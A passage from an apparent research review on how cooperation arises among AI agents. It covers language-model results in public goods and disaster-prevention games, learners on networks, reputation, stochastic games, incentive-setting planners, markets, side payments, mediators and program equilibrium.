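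Newer models do not consistently cooperate more or less than older ones. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 29% for 2.5 and 57% for 3. All six models faced the same range of opponents, so the comparison is fairly sound. (Affonso reports a 33-fold decline for OpenAI by comparing GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The decline from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini is eightfold.) If general ability were the main influence, cooperation should have moved in the same direction at both companies.

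Affonso argues that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning does. This is clearest for Anthropic's four larger models, which all cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 54% and Google's from 8% to 57%, so the developer is a poor guide to how either company's models will play. Affonso does not test the claim formally, and newer models have since replaced most of the 25 models tested.

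### Groups with and without sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let language models choose between a group with sanctions and a group without, as Gürerk and colleagues had done with people. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds of the same public goods game. In each round, every copy chose a group and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The multiplier was again 1.6.

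Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards and punishments, which had the same effects as in the original experiment. Each copy earned 52 tokens in the round if everyone contributed everything and spent nothing on sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributed. The copies could see what the others had done in the last five rounds, but the program shuffled their identities every round, so no copy could track a particular partner.

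Free riding in the table means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 46.8 | 99.6% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 41.4 | 59% | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 45.7 | 98% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 48.1 | 98% | 0% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 39.8 | 28% | 69% |
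| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 43.5 | 48% | 51% |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 43.7 | 43% | 7% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 41.5 | 100% | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 37.0 | 70% | 30% |

The first four models answer directly, and the rest are reasoning models. All four direct models contributed more than any reasoning model, and three of them almost always chose the group with sanctions. The o1-mini copies gradually left that group and stopped contributing. At low and medium effort, the o3-mini copies kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened. The copies of o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran these last two only once because of the cost, and ran the others five times.

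The claim in the paper's subtitle that reasoning models become free-riders fits o1-mini much better than o3-mini. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, it contributed more but earned less because of punishment. A reward only moves a token from one copy to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. At high reasoning effort, copies contributed an average of 12.6 tokens, so without punishment they would have earned 40 + 0.6 × 12.6, or about 47.6. They earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

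Llama 3.3 70B contributed about as much as people did in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment. People punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the reverse, and GPT-4o never punished.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had the models explain each decision, and used GPT-4o to sort the explanations. The models that sustained cooperation gave cooperative reasons for 92% of their contribution decisions, compared with 28% for o1-mini. But they also cited economic self-interest for 86% of these decisions, nearly as often as o1-mini (92%). One of Llama's explanations was that contributing everything would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. This is wrong, because in a group of seven a contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the contributor. Llama also mentioned that the others might reward it, which is a better reason. Still, some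 of its cooperation may have come from a mistake that o1-mini did not make.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* tested groups of four players in repeated games, using every combination of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. Groups that included o1 cooperated less over time and earned less in total, even when some of their members were GPT-4o.

Cooperativeness may not be a fixed trait of a model. Llama 3.3 70B contributed the most in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, but in Affonso's games it cooperated only 20% of the time, less often than 20 of the other 24 models.

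### Contributing whatever the risk

If a model contributes because it has reasoned well, its contributions should depend on what is at stake. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a game in which six players try to prevent a disaster. Each player starts with 40 units and, in each of ten rounds, pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they lose everything with probability p.

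To reach the target, players must contribute 20 each on average, which leaves them with an average of 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The group therefore does better by reaching the target only if p is above 1/2. When p is 0, there is no danger and every contribution is wasted.

Huynh and colleagues tested five models, each playing with copies of itself. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about 20 units each at every risk above zero. At zero risk, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing, but the other three contributed between 18 and 21, and the fifth model, Grok 4.20, contributed 37. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people succeeded half of the time when the risk was 0.9, but never when it was 0.1.

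The models' behaviour looks more like a habit of contributing an equal share than a calculation of what earns most. Huynh and colleagues separately asked the models whether contributing 2 every round or contributing nothing would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but in the game they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain why they contributed at low risk, but not why Claude and Gemini contributed at zero risk.

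Qwen usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, even when its group needed that contribution to reach the target. Defecting in the last round is the right move in a prisoner's dilemma, but in this game it often cost the whole group its savings. Groups of six Gemini copies reached the target in every game, while groups of five Gemini copies and one Qwen copy reached it in only 11 of 30.

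GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite are the newest models in any of these experiments, but they are not the most capable models available in late 2026. Huynh and colleagues chose them because companies might run them in large numbers.

### Why models differ

Instructions to maximise points may explain some defection, but not o1-mini's free riding, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the models no goal. A stated goal can still change how a model plays. When Huynh and colleagues told the players that only their own cash payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk, and Qwen's contribution fell to about 5, though Grok still contributed 37. At a risk of p = 0.1, where a selfish player might also prefer to keep everything, Claude and Gemini went back to contributing about 20. The selfish goal therefore stopped most of the plainly wasteful contributions,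 but only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly responded to the size of the risk, contributing about 8 at p = 0.1 and 20 at p = 0.9.

Familiarity with textbook games may also matter. Training data probably includes many explanations of why a selfish player should defect, and a reasoning model may be more likely to recall one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that o1-mini appealed to game-theoretic equilibrium in 36% of its contribution decisions, against 4% for the cooperative models. When they described the game as a community project instead, o1-mini's free riding fell from 69% to 46%. They conclude that the wording made little difference, since o1-mini still cooperated far less than Llama. They tested the new wording in only one run, but the size of the drop suggests that recognising the game contributes to the free riding. Affonso's neutral letters remove one clue, but a model could still recognise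 the standard payoffs.

The evidence that reasoning itself causes defection is weak outside OpenAI's early reasoning models. Affonso tested three pairs of models, each with a reasoning and a standard version:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% of the time with reasoning and 40% without it.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 27% of the time with reasoning and 29% without it.
- DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated 37% of the time, and its standard model, V3, 31%.

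R1 cooperated more than V3 only because it was more forgiving. It cooperated after 23% of defections, compared with 9% for V3, but returned cooperation slightly less often. That makes R1 easier to exploit, so its extra cooperation is not obviously an improvement. These comparisons involve only three pairs of models, but all use the same games and the same range of opponents. A comparison of GPT-4o with o1-mini may also reflect other differences in how OpenAI trained the two models.

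Real differences in ability probably explain some of the variation, but greater ability can either increase or reduce cooperation. A model must notice that its opponent reciprocates before it has a selfish reason to cooperate, and Fan and colleagues (2024) found that some earlier models failed to recognise even an opponent that copied their moves. Better pattern recognition should therefore increase cooperation in repeated two-player games. In a large group where nobody can retaliate effectively, the same improvement may only make it clearer that free riding brings a higher payoff.

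### Hundreds of agents

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents. Asking a model for every move in groups of that size would be expensive, so they asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. In half of the prompts they asked for a selfish strategy, and in the other half for one that served the group. The experiment therefore measures how models carry out these instructions, not how cooperative they are without them.

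Three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote 9,216 strategies for a public goods game, a game resembling the disaster game above, and a game in which players harvested a shared resource that could run out. The players could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones.

The "selfish" strategies differed between models. In the public goods game, groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish strategies still did well, because many of these strategies cooperated until near the end. Groups made up entirely of GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies earned almost the lowest total possible.

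Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with an agent. Users tended to copy the model and instruction of those who earned more. The table shows the group's total payoff after many generations, from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65% | 4% |
| **Disaster prevention** | 57% | 23% |
| **Shared resource** | 91% | 15% |

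In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games. One reason is that an individual's contribution matters less in a larger group. In the public goods game, contributions double before the group shares them, so each unit contributed returns 1/2 to the contributor in a group of 4 but only 1/32 in a group of 64.

Chance also helps cooperation in small groups. If half of all users give cooperative instructions, 1 in 16 random groups of four will contain only such users. These groups earn a lot, so others copy them. A random group of 64 will almost never contain only cooperative users, so others usually copy the selfish agents in mixed groups instead.

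Huynh and colleagues found a related effect when they varied the population size but kept groups at six agents. Within a group, whoever contributes least keeps the most. When the whole population was a single group, imitation therefore favoured Qwen, and groups reached the target less often than if users had chosen their models at random. When 30 agents formed many different groups, imitation favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, because its groups succeeded more often and agents could copy successful agents in other groups.

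## Which features of an environment make cooperation easier to learn?

Cooperation is easier to learn when defection soon leaves the defector worse off. Stable partners, a choice of partners and shared reputations can help, because they make a defector's later partners more likely to respond to the defection. An environment that deteriorates after defection has a similar effect, and so does an outside planner who rewards cooperation. More information about the other players sometimes helps, but it sometimes makes exploitation easier.

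### Meeting the same partner again

With the running payoffs and δ = 0.9, defecting on a single partner who uses grim trigger gains 1 now but loses 1 in each of an expected nine further rounds.

Now suppose the player has k partners and meets one at random each round, and each partner knows only how the player has treated that partner. The expected loss falls to 9/k, so defection becomes the better choice only when the player has ten or more partners. If every partner hears about every defection, the loss returns to 9, however many partners there are.

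A higher δ also makes adapting players more likely to find a cooperative equilibrium. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, simulated electricity users who all prefer to run their appliances at the same time but would save money by taking turns. Turn-taking could be an equilibrium once δ exceeded 0.5. At 0.51, most of the 1,000 simulated populations still ended up with everyone using the preferred time, but more of them learned to take turns when δ was 0.95.

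### Dense and sparse networks

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 learners on networks where each played the prisoner's dilemma only with its neighbours, in random order. Each learner had its own deep Q-network and saw its opponent's previous move, which might have been against a different learner. The discount factor was 0.99, far above the threshold of 0.2 for this experiment's payoffs.

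Denser networks led to more defection. When Son and colleagues linked pairs of learners at random, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link exceeded 20%, or about six neighbours per learner. In another type of network, learners always had four neighbours on average, but rewiring some links to distant parts of the network shortened the average path between learners. Mutual defection stayed below 60% of interactions when this path was longer than 3.5 links, and rose above 90% in some networks where it was shorter than 3.

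Son and colleagues suggest that having more neighbours works like having a lower discount factor. The comparison is loose, because even a new opponent has seen the learner's last defection. Having more neighbours instead makes successive opponents more likely to use different strategies, so the learner gets less reliable evidence about whether defection leads to retaliation.

For the rewired networks, they argue that defection spreads faster when paths are short. That is plausible, but rewiring also breaks up clusters of learners who share neighbours, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

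### Choosing partners and recognising them

Partner choice gives a learner a reason to cooperate, because a cooperative record attracts partners, but it also lets the learner use others' records to find someone to exploit. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) describes this conflict and reports a 2020 finding by Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi that even purely selfish learners can learn to cooperate when they choose their partners. The 2024 paper's experiments mixed selfish learners with others that learned from a moral reward instead of their game payoff, such as a fixed reward for every act of cooperation or for every defection. Some of these other types steered the selfish learners towards cooperation.

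Son and colleagues also let each of their 32 learners choose a partner from the whole population. Mutual cooperation became common, whereas random matching in dense networks had usually led to defection. When learners saw each potential partner's last five or ten moves, cooperation rose, then fell as defectors exploited the cooperators, and recovered after more cooperators had learned to retaliate.

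Longer records slowed this process. A learner that always cooperates and one that retaliates may both have cooperated in their last round, so a defector that sees only one move cannot tell them apart. With a longer record, it can choose the unconditional cooperator and avoid the retaliator.

Son and colleagues then also revealed each opponent's identity. With only one past move visible, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions. With five or ten, it was above 50% and no longer differed statistically significantly from the runs without identities. Identities therefore clearly hindered cooperation only when learners knew little else about each other.

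According to Son and colleagues, identities make learning harder for cooperators than for defectors. A defector can choose one victim and only has to learn to defect against that learner, but a cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn separately whether to punish each one. A longer record lets the cooperator use a general rule instead, such as defecting against anyone who has often defected.

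Recognising partners is not always harmful, though. In the calculation with k partners, retaliation depends on each partner remembering who defected. But in Son and colleagues' experiment, learners could retaliate without knowing whom they faced, because the record showed each learner's recent moves.

### Reputation and gossip

*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) studied how reputations spread among 15 learners in a prisoner's dilemma with the running payoffs. In each of 1,000 rounds, the learners were split at random into groups of five, and each chose one move to play against everyone in its group. A learner formed a good opinion of anyone who cooperated and a bad opinion of anyone who defected while it cooperated. If both defected, it formed no new opinion of the other. Learners then averaged their opinions with those of others within a set distance.

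In Wu and Silva's experiment, learners with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while those without reputations always defected. However, each learner's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, was also added to its reward. Steady cooperators approach a reputation of 1 and steady exploiters of cooperators approach −1, a difference of nearly 2 per round, whereas defecting adds only 1 to the game payoff. The reputation bonus could therefore make cooperation worthwhile even if no other learner responded to reputations. The experiment shows that learners will cooperate when a good reputation is directly rewarded, but it is weak evidence that reputation alone would sustain cooperation.

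How far opinions spread made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma. Wu and Silva suggest this was because learners met so many others directly that they learned little more from gossip.

Gossip mattered more in Harvest, a grid game in which ten learners collect apples. Apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain nearby, and not at all when none do. As in Gathering, learners can temporarily remove each other with a beam. Without reputations, the average return peaked at about 67 and then fell to about 50 as learners depleted the apples. With reputations, it was above 110. Sharing opinions with the whole population produced the highest return and the most sustainable harvesting, but also more inequality. Wu and Silva suggest that a learner with a bad reputation became a target for everyone and had little chance to recover. Sharing opinions only locally kept most of the benefit without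 this inequality.

The learners always reported their opinions truthfully. If they could lie, a defector could damage a competitor's reputation or improve its own, so these results probably overstate how well gossip would work among selfish agents.

### When cooperation leads to a better game

In the Gathering game, where the researchers set how fast apples regrow, slow regrowth made agents more aggressive. In Harvest, the rate of regrowth depends on how the agents behave. Game theorists model this kind of feedback with a stochastic game, in which the players' moves in one round affect which game they play in the next.

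Suppose two players play either a rich game, with the payoffs from the running example, or a poor game, in which every payoff is halved. They start in the rich game. After each round, they play the rich game next if both cooperated and the poor game otherwise. The table shows a player's own payoffs.

| | Rich game, other cooperates | Rich game, other defects | Poor game, other cooperates | Poor game, other defects |
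|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If the players repeated either game on its own, grim trigger would sustain cooperation only at δ of at least 1/2. When the games are linked, a player who defects earns 3 once and then 0.5 a round instead of 1, because both players keep defecting in the poor game. Cooperation is worthwhile when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + 0.5δ/(1 − δ), or

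**δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4.**

At δ = 0.45, for example, cooperation is worth about 3.64 and defection about 3.41. In the rich game alone, defection would be worth about 3.82, so cooperation would fail.

The poor game affects this threshold only through its payoff for mutual defection, 0.5. A poor game that reduced only the benefits of cooperation would make no difference to grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection. But *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018) uses a model to show that such a game can help a more forgiving strategy.

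In their model, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2 in the rich game or 1.2 in the poor game. Mutual defection earns 0 in both. Suppose both players use Pavlov, which cooperates if both made the same move in the previous round. A player who defects gains 1. In the next round both defect, so the defector loses the 1 that mutual cooperation would have earned. In the round after that both cooperate again, but they are still in the poor game, so the defector earns 0.2 instead of 1. These losses outweigh the gain when

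δ + 0.8δ² ≥ 1,

which requires a δ of at least about 0.66. In either game alone, no δ below 1 is high enough for Pavlov to deter defection. As Hilbe and colleagues put it, defectors "lose out twice", first because the other player cooperates less and then because the game itself is worse.

Each simulated population had 100 players, who tended to copy those with higher payoffs. With these values, the players soon cooperated almost all the time in the linked games, but little in either game alone. The same happened in a four-player public goods game.

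Hilbe and colleagues then tried all eight ways in which the number of cooperators in one round could determine the next game. Players spent more time in the rich game in six of them, but cooperated only in the two where mutual cooperation led to the rich game and mutual defection to the poor one. The game that followed a one-sided defection didn't matter. In the calculation for Pavlov, this is because both players defect in the next round, and mutual defection earns 0 in either game.

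*Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, a study of populations on networks, found the opposite pattern. The game that followed a one-sided defection mattered a great deal, and the game that followed mutual defection mattered less. The players in that model do not retaliate, so moving to a worse game after a one-sided defection probably penalises defectors as retaliation otherwise would.

Cooperation is easiest to learn when defection quickly makes future contributions less valuable. Hilbe and colleagues compared four versions of a four-player game. In three of them, the value of contributions depended on how many players had contributed in the previous round. Players cooperated 90% of the time when a single defection immediately reduced the value to its minimum, 77% when the value fell gradually, and 68% when it fell only after more players defected. In the fourth version, contributions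 always kept their full value, and players cooperated only 15% of the time.

Feedback from the environment can also make cooperation impossible. The supplement to the paper describes a game by Hilbe and colleagues in which the first player to defect while the other cooperates gains a permanent advantage. Retaliation cannot undo it, so both players defect in equilibrium however patient they are. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) found that cooperation sometimes requires players to know the state of the environment, but is sometimes most common when they don't.

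These simulations involve imitation, so they do not show what naive learners would do. In the rich and poor games from the table, a Q-learner with γ = 0.9 that faces a random opponent would still learn to defect at first. In the poor game, though, the margin would be small, with its estimates approaching 10 for defecting and 9.95 for cooperating once. If the poor game were worth a tenth as much as the rich one instead of half, the learner would cooperate in the poor game to leave it, so it would have some reason to cooperate before its opponent had learned to reciprocate.

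### A planner that learns which incentives to offer

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) added a planning agent that observes two learners' moves and gives each learner an extra reward or penalty. The planner aims to maximise the learners' total payoff from the original game. Its rewards don't change that total directly, so it has to predict how they will change what the learners do next.

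The planner uses the same idea as LOLA. Let θᵢ be learner i's policy parameters, ηᵢ its step size and Bᵢ the extra reward it expects from the planner. Let V be the learners' total payoff without these extra rewards. The planner updates its own parameters θₚ, with step size ηₚ, by

**θₚ ← θₚ + ηₚ Σᵢ ηᵢ(∇ₚ∇ᵢBᵢ)ᵀ∇ᵢV.**

The last factor, ∇ᵢV, measures how a change in learner i's policy would affect the total payoff. The factor before it measures how the planner can change the direction of that learner's next step. The planner therefore adjusts its rewards so that each learner's next step increases the total payoff.

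Baumann and colleagues tested the planner on three games. The learners played each game 4,000 times with no memory of earlier moves, so they could not retaliate. The planner then stopped intervening, and the learners played another 4,000 times. The table shows the chance that both cooperated at the end of each stage.

| | Without the planner | With the planner | After the planner stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
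| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| **Chicken** | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation survived fully only in the Stag Hunt, where it is an equilibrium without extra rewards. It collapsed in the prisoner's dilemma, and results in Chicken varied widely between runs.

The prisoner's dilemma needed a permanent planner, but the planner had to intervene less over time. At first, it rewarded cooperation, which was still rare, so it gave out few rewards. Once cooperation was common, it switched to punishing defection. By then the learners hardly ever defected, so the planner rarely had to act.

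The results above assume that the planner was given the exact effect of each policy on payoffs. When it had to estimate these effects from play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3%, and the average size of its interventions rose from 0.77 to 3.31 a round. Mutual cooperation also fell, to 91.4%, when the planner could only move payoffs from one learner to the other.

A temporary planner might have a more lasting effect in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation can be an equilibrium between patient players. But the learners would also have to learn to retaliate, and a planner that prevents almost all defection would give them little practice. Baumann and colleagues did not test this case.

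### Changing the rules without changing the payoffs

Rules about who can deal with whom, and in what order, can affect results even when agents and payoffs stay the same. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, tested this with language models in a small market. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible set of trades was worth 120 in total. Four models from 2025 each played ten markets of five periods under each of five sets of rules:

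- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers name prices and buyers choose among them.
- In a posted-bid market, buyers name prices and sellers choose.
- In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and either accept an existing offer, make a new one or pass.
- In bilateral bargaining, random pairs each name a price once and trade if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's.

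The table shows how much of the possible gain the agents achieved.

| | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Call market** | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| **Posted offers** | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| **Posted bids** | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| **Double auction** | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 71.5% |
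| **Bilateral bargaining** | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 56.4% |

The gap between the best and worst rules, averaged over models, is about 32 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst models, averaged over rules, is about 24 points, from 81% for GPT-5 to 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rules therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of model. The particular combination of model and rules mattered more than either, accounting for about 46% of the variation among the 20 results in the table, compared with 32% for the rules and 22% for the model.

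This market is not a prisoner's dilemma, because a trade benefits both sides and the seller cannot take the payment without delivering the item. The experiment therefore cannot show which rules would discourage defection. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of the four models in the call market and the worst in the double auction, which suggests that a ranking of models under one set of rules may not hold under another.

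## Which payments, contracts and commitments make cooperation an equilibrium?

Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a single round if something each player receives or does depends on the other player's choice. Binding payments, an agreement to share earnings, a mediator, or computer programs that read each other before moving can all create this link. Payments and sharing can make cooperation the dominant strategy. With a mediator or readable programs, mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. All the calculations below assume the arrangement is already in force and do not address whether selfish players would agree to it.

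### Paying the other player to cooperate

Suppose each player has to pay the other an amount x for cooperating, as in Andreoni and Varian's experiment. The payments cancel if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, that player earns 0 from the game and receives x, while the defector earns 3 and pays x. If both defect, nobody pays. Cooperating is therefore better against a cooperator when 2 > 3 − x, and better against a defector when x > 1. Both conditions come to **x > 1**. With x = 1.5, the matrix becomes:

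| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 0.5 more whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. With other payoffs, x must exceed both T − R and P − S.

A payment of exactly 1 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium but is not quite enough to rule out mutual defection. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) uses this amount in an example whose payoffs are the running ones minus 2. With this payment, each player's payoff depends only on the other's move. On the running scale, it is 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. Neither player has any reason to prefer one move, so every combination of moves is an equilibrium, including mutual defection.

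Both players also have to make binding promises. If only the row player promises to pay 1.5, the column player does best to cooperate, but the row player still does best to defect. The row player then earns 3 and pays out 1.5, so each ends up with 1.5, which is more than they get from mutual defection but less than they get from mutual cooperation.

A contract can produce the same matrix by requiring a player who defects on a cooperator to pay the cooperator x. No money changes hands when both players cooperate.

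### Sharing earnings

Players can agree to share their earnings instead of paying each other for particular actions. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) use this idea to measure how severe a social dilemma is. In the two-player version, each player keeps a fraction s of their earnings and gives the rest to the other.

If both players make the same move, they earn the same amount and the transfers cancel, leaving 2 each for cooperation and 1 each for defection. If only one defects, the defector keeps 3s and the cooperator receives 3(1 − s). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

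2 ≥ 3s and 3(1 − s) ≥ 1,

and both conditions come to **s ≤ 2/3**. Willis, Du and colleagues call this limit the game's symmetrical self-interest level. Below it, cooperation is strictly dominant. At exactly 2/3, cooperation is weakly dominant only in the loose sense that it never does worse than defection. It never does better either, because the payoffs are the same as with a side payment of 1.

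The limit is higher in milder dilemmas, where cooperating helps the other player more relative to what the cooperator gives up. In the running example, cooperating lowers a player's own earnings by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If each player keeps a fraction s of their earnings and gives the other the rest, the cooperator loses s and gets back 2(1 − s). These are equal at s = 2/3, so players can keep up to 2/3 of their earnings. In the example that Willis, Du and colleagues use, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, so cooperating gives the other player 3 for the same loss of 1, and players can keep up to 3/4.

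In the running example, keeping a share s has the same effect as setting the side payment x to 3(1 − s), so players who split everything equally face the matrix above. A sharing agreement needs only a record of what each player earned, whereas a payment for cooperation requires a definition of cooperation, which is hard to write for a game with many situations and actions.

With n players, each keeps a share s of their own payoff and divides the rest equally among the others. Keeping 1/n always makes cooperation an equilibrium, because everyone then receives an equal share of the total and so wants it to be as large as possible. How much more than 1/n players can keep depends on the game. Suppose there are three players, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 but gives the other two a total of 3 to split. Cooperation is then an equilibrium only if each player keeps at most 3/5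 of their payoff.

If the players stand in a circle and each one's cooperation benefits only the next, the limit with equal division is still 3/5. But if players give only to the person whose cooperation benefits them, they can keep up to 3/4 of their earnings. Willis, Du and colleagues call this second figure the general self-interest level because it allows any pattern of transfers.

They also note that the same level applies when players repeat the game for a known number of rounds. If the agreement makes cooperation dominant in the last round, the backward induction that undermines cooperation in the ordinary finite game instead leads to cooperation in every earlier round.

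### Promises from an outsider

Someone outside the game can also promise to pay players if certain outcomes occur. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outsider who can do only this, and cannot change the rules, forbid any action or fine anyone. The k is the amount the outsider has to pay once the players respond, which can be much less than the amount promised.

In their opening example, two agents each choose between a fast service provider and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much (3 or 2). The outsider wants them to choose different providers, so it promises 10 to agent 1 if both choose the fast one and 10 to agent 2 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does best to choose the fast provider whatever agent 2 does (13 against 4, or 6 against 2).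 Agent 2 likewise does best to choose the slow one (4 against 3, or 12 against 6). They therefore choose different providers, and the outsider pays nothing.

Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is not free in this way. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest price of making an outcome z the players' rational choice is

**k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z)],**

where z₋ᵢ is what the others do in z. This is the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to depart from it. A player who defects on a cooperator gains 3 − 2 = 1, so the price for two players is 2. The outsider could promise each player 1 for cooperating with a cooperator and 1.5 for cooperating with a defector. Against a cooperator, both moves then earn 3, and against a defector, cooperating earns 1.5 instead of 1. Cooperation is now weakly dominant. The outsider pays 1 to each player, and the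 offers of 1.5 never fall due.

An outsider can use promised payments to bring about an outcome at no cost exactly when it is already an equilibrium, because no player then has a gain from deviating that the outsider must match. The only promises needed are ones that protect each player if someone else deviates, and if they work, nobody does. In the Stag Hunt, an outsider could promise to compensate any hunter whose partner fails to turn up. Both would then hunt the stag, and the outsider would pay nothing.

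If the players are patient, both playing grim trigger is an equilibrium of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so an outsider could in principle make grim trigger dominant at no cost by promising payments. But the promised payments would have to depend on the players' whole strategies, including what they would have done after moves that never happened. An observer who sees only the moves cannot tell grim trigger from unconditional cooperation when both players cooperate throughout.

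The price of 2 also depends on the outsider being unable to fine anyone. With the binding fine on defection described at the start of the report, nobody would have to pay anything.

### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator needs no money. It publishes a plan in advance, and each player can either delegate to it or choose their own move. The mediator can act only for players who have delegated. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2021) formally defines such a game by giving each player the extra option of delegating.

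In one plan, a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for the delegating player if only one does. The table gives a player's own payoff.

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If both players delegate to the mediator, each earns 2. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that player, so the other earns 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Either deviation earns less than 2, so delegation by both players is an equilibrium, which researchers call a mediated equilibrium.

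Delegating is also weakly dominant. It earns as much as defecting when the other player does not delegate, and more when the other does. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to defect earns 1 by either defecting or delegating.

Under this plan, the mediator defects even against a player who cooperates independently, because it observes only who has delegated. McAleer and colleagues allow mediators that also observe the moves of players who don't delegate. Such a mediator could cooperate with independent cooperators and defect only against defectors.

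Players may refuse to delegate to a mediator that aims only for the highest total payoff. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) shows this in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the second player can also sacrifice its own payoff to raise the total. A mediator that always chooses the sacrifice leaves this player worse off than defecting would, so the player does not delegate. The best plan that both players will accept uses the sacrifice half of the time and mutual cooperation the other half, which leaves the second player indifferent between delegating and defecting.

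### Programs that read each other

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) removed the third party. Each player submits a computer program that takes the other player's program as input and outputs a move. This is possible because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

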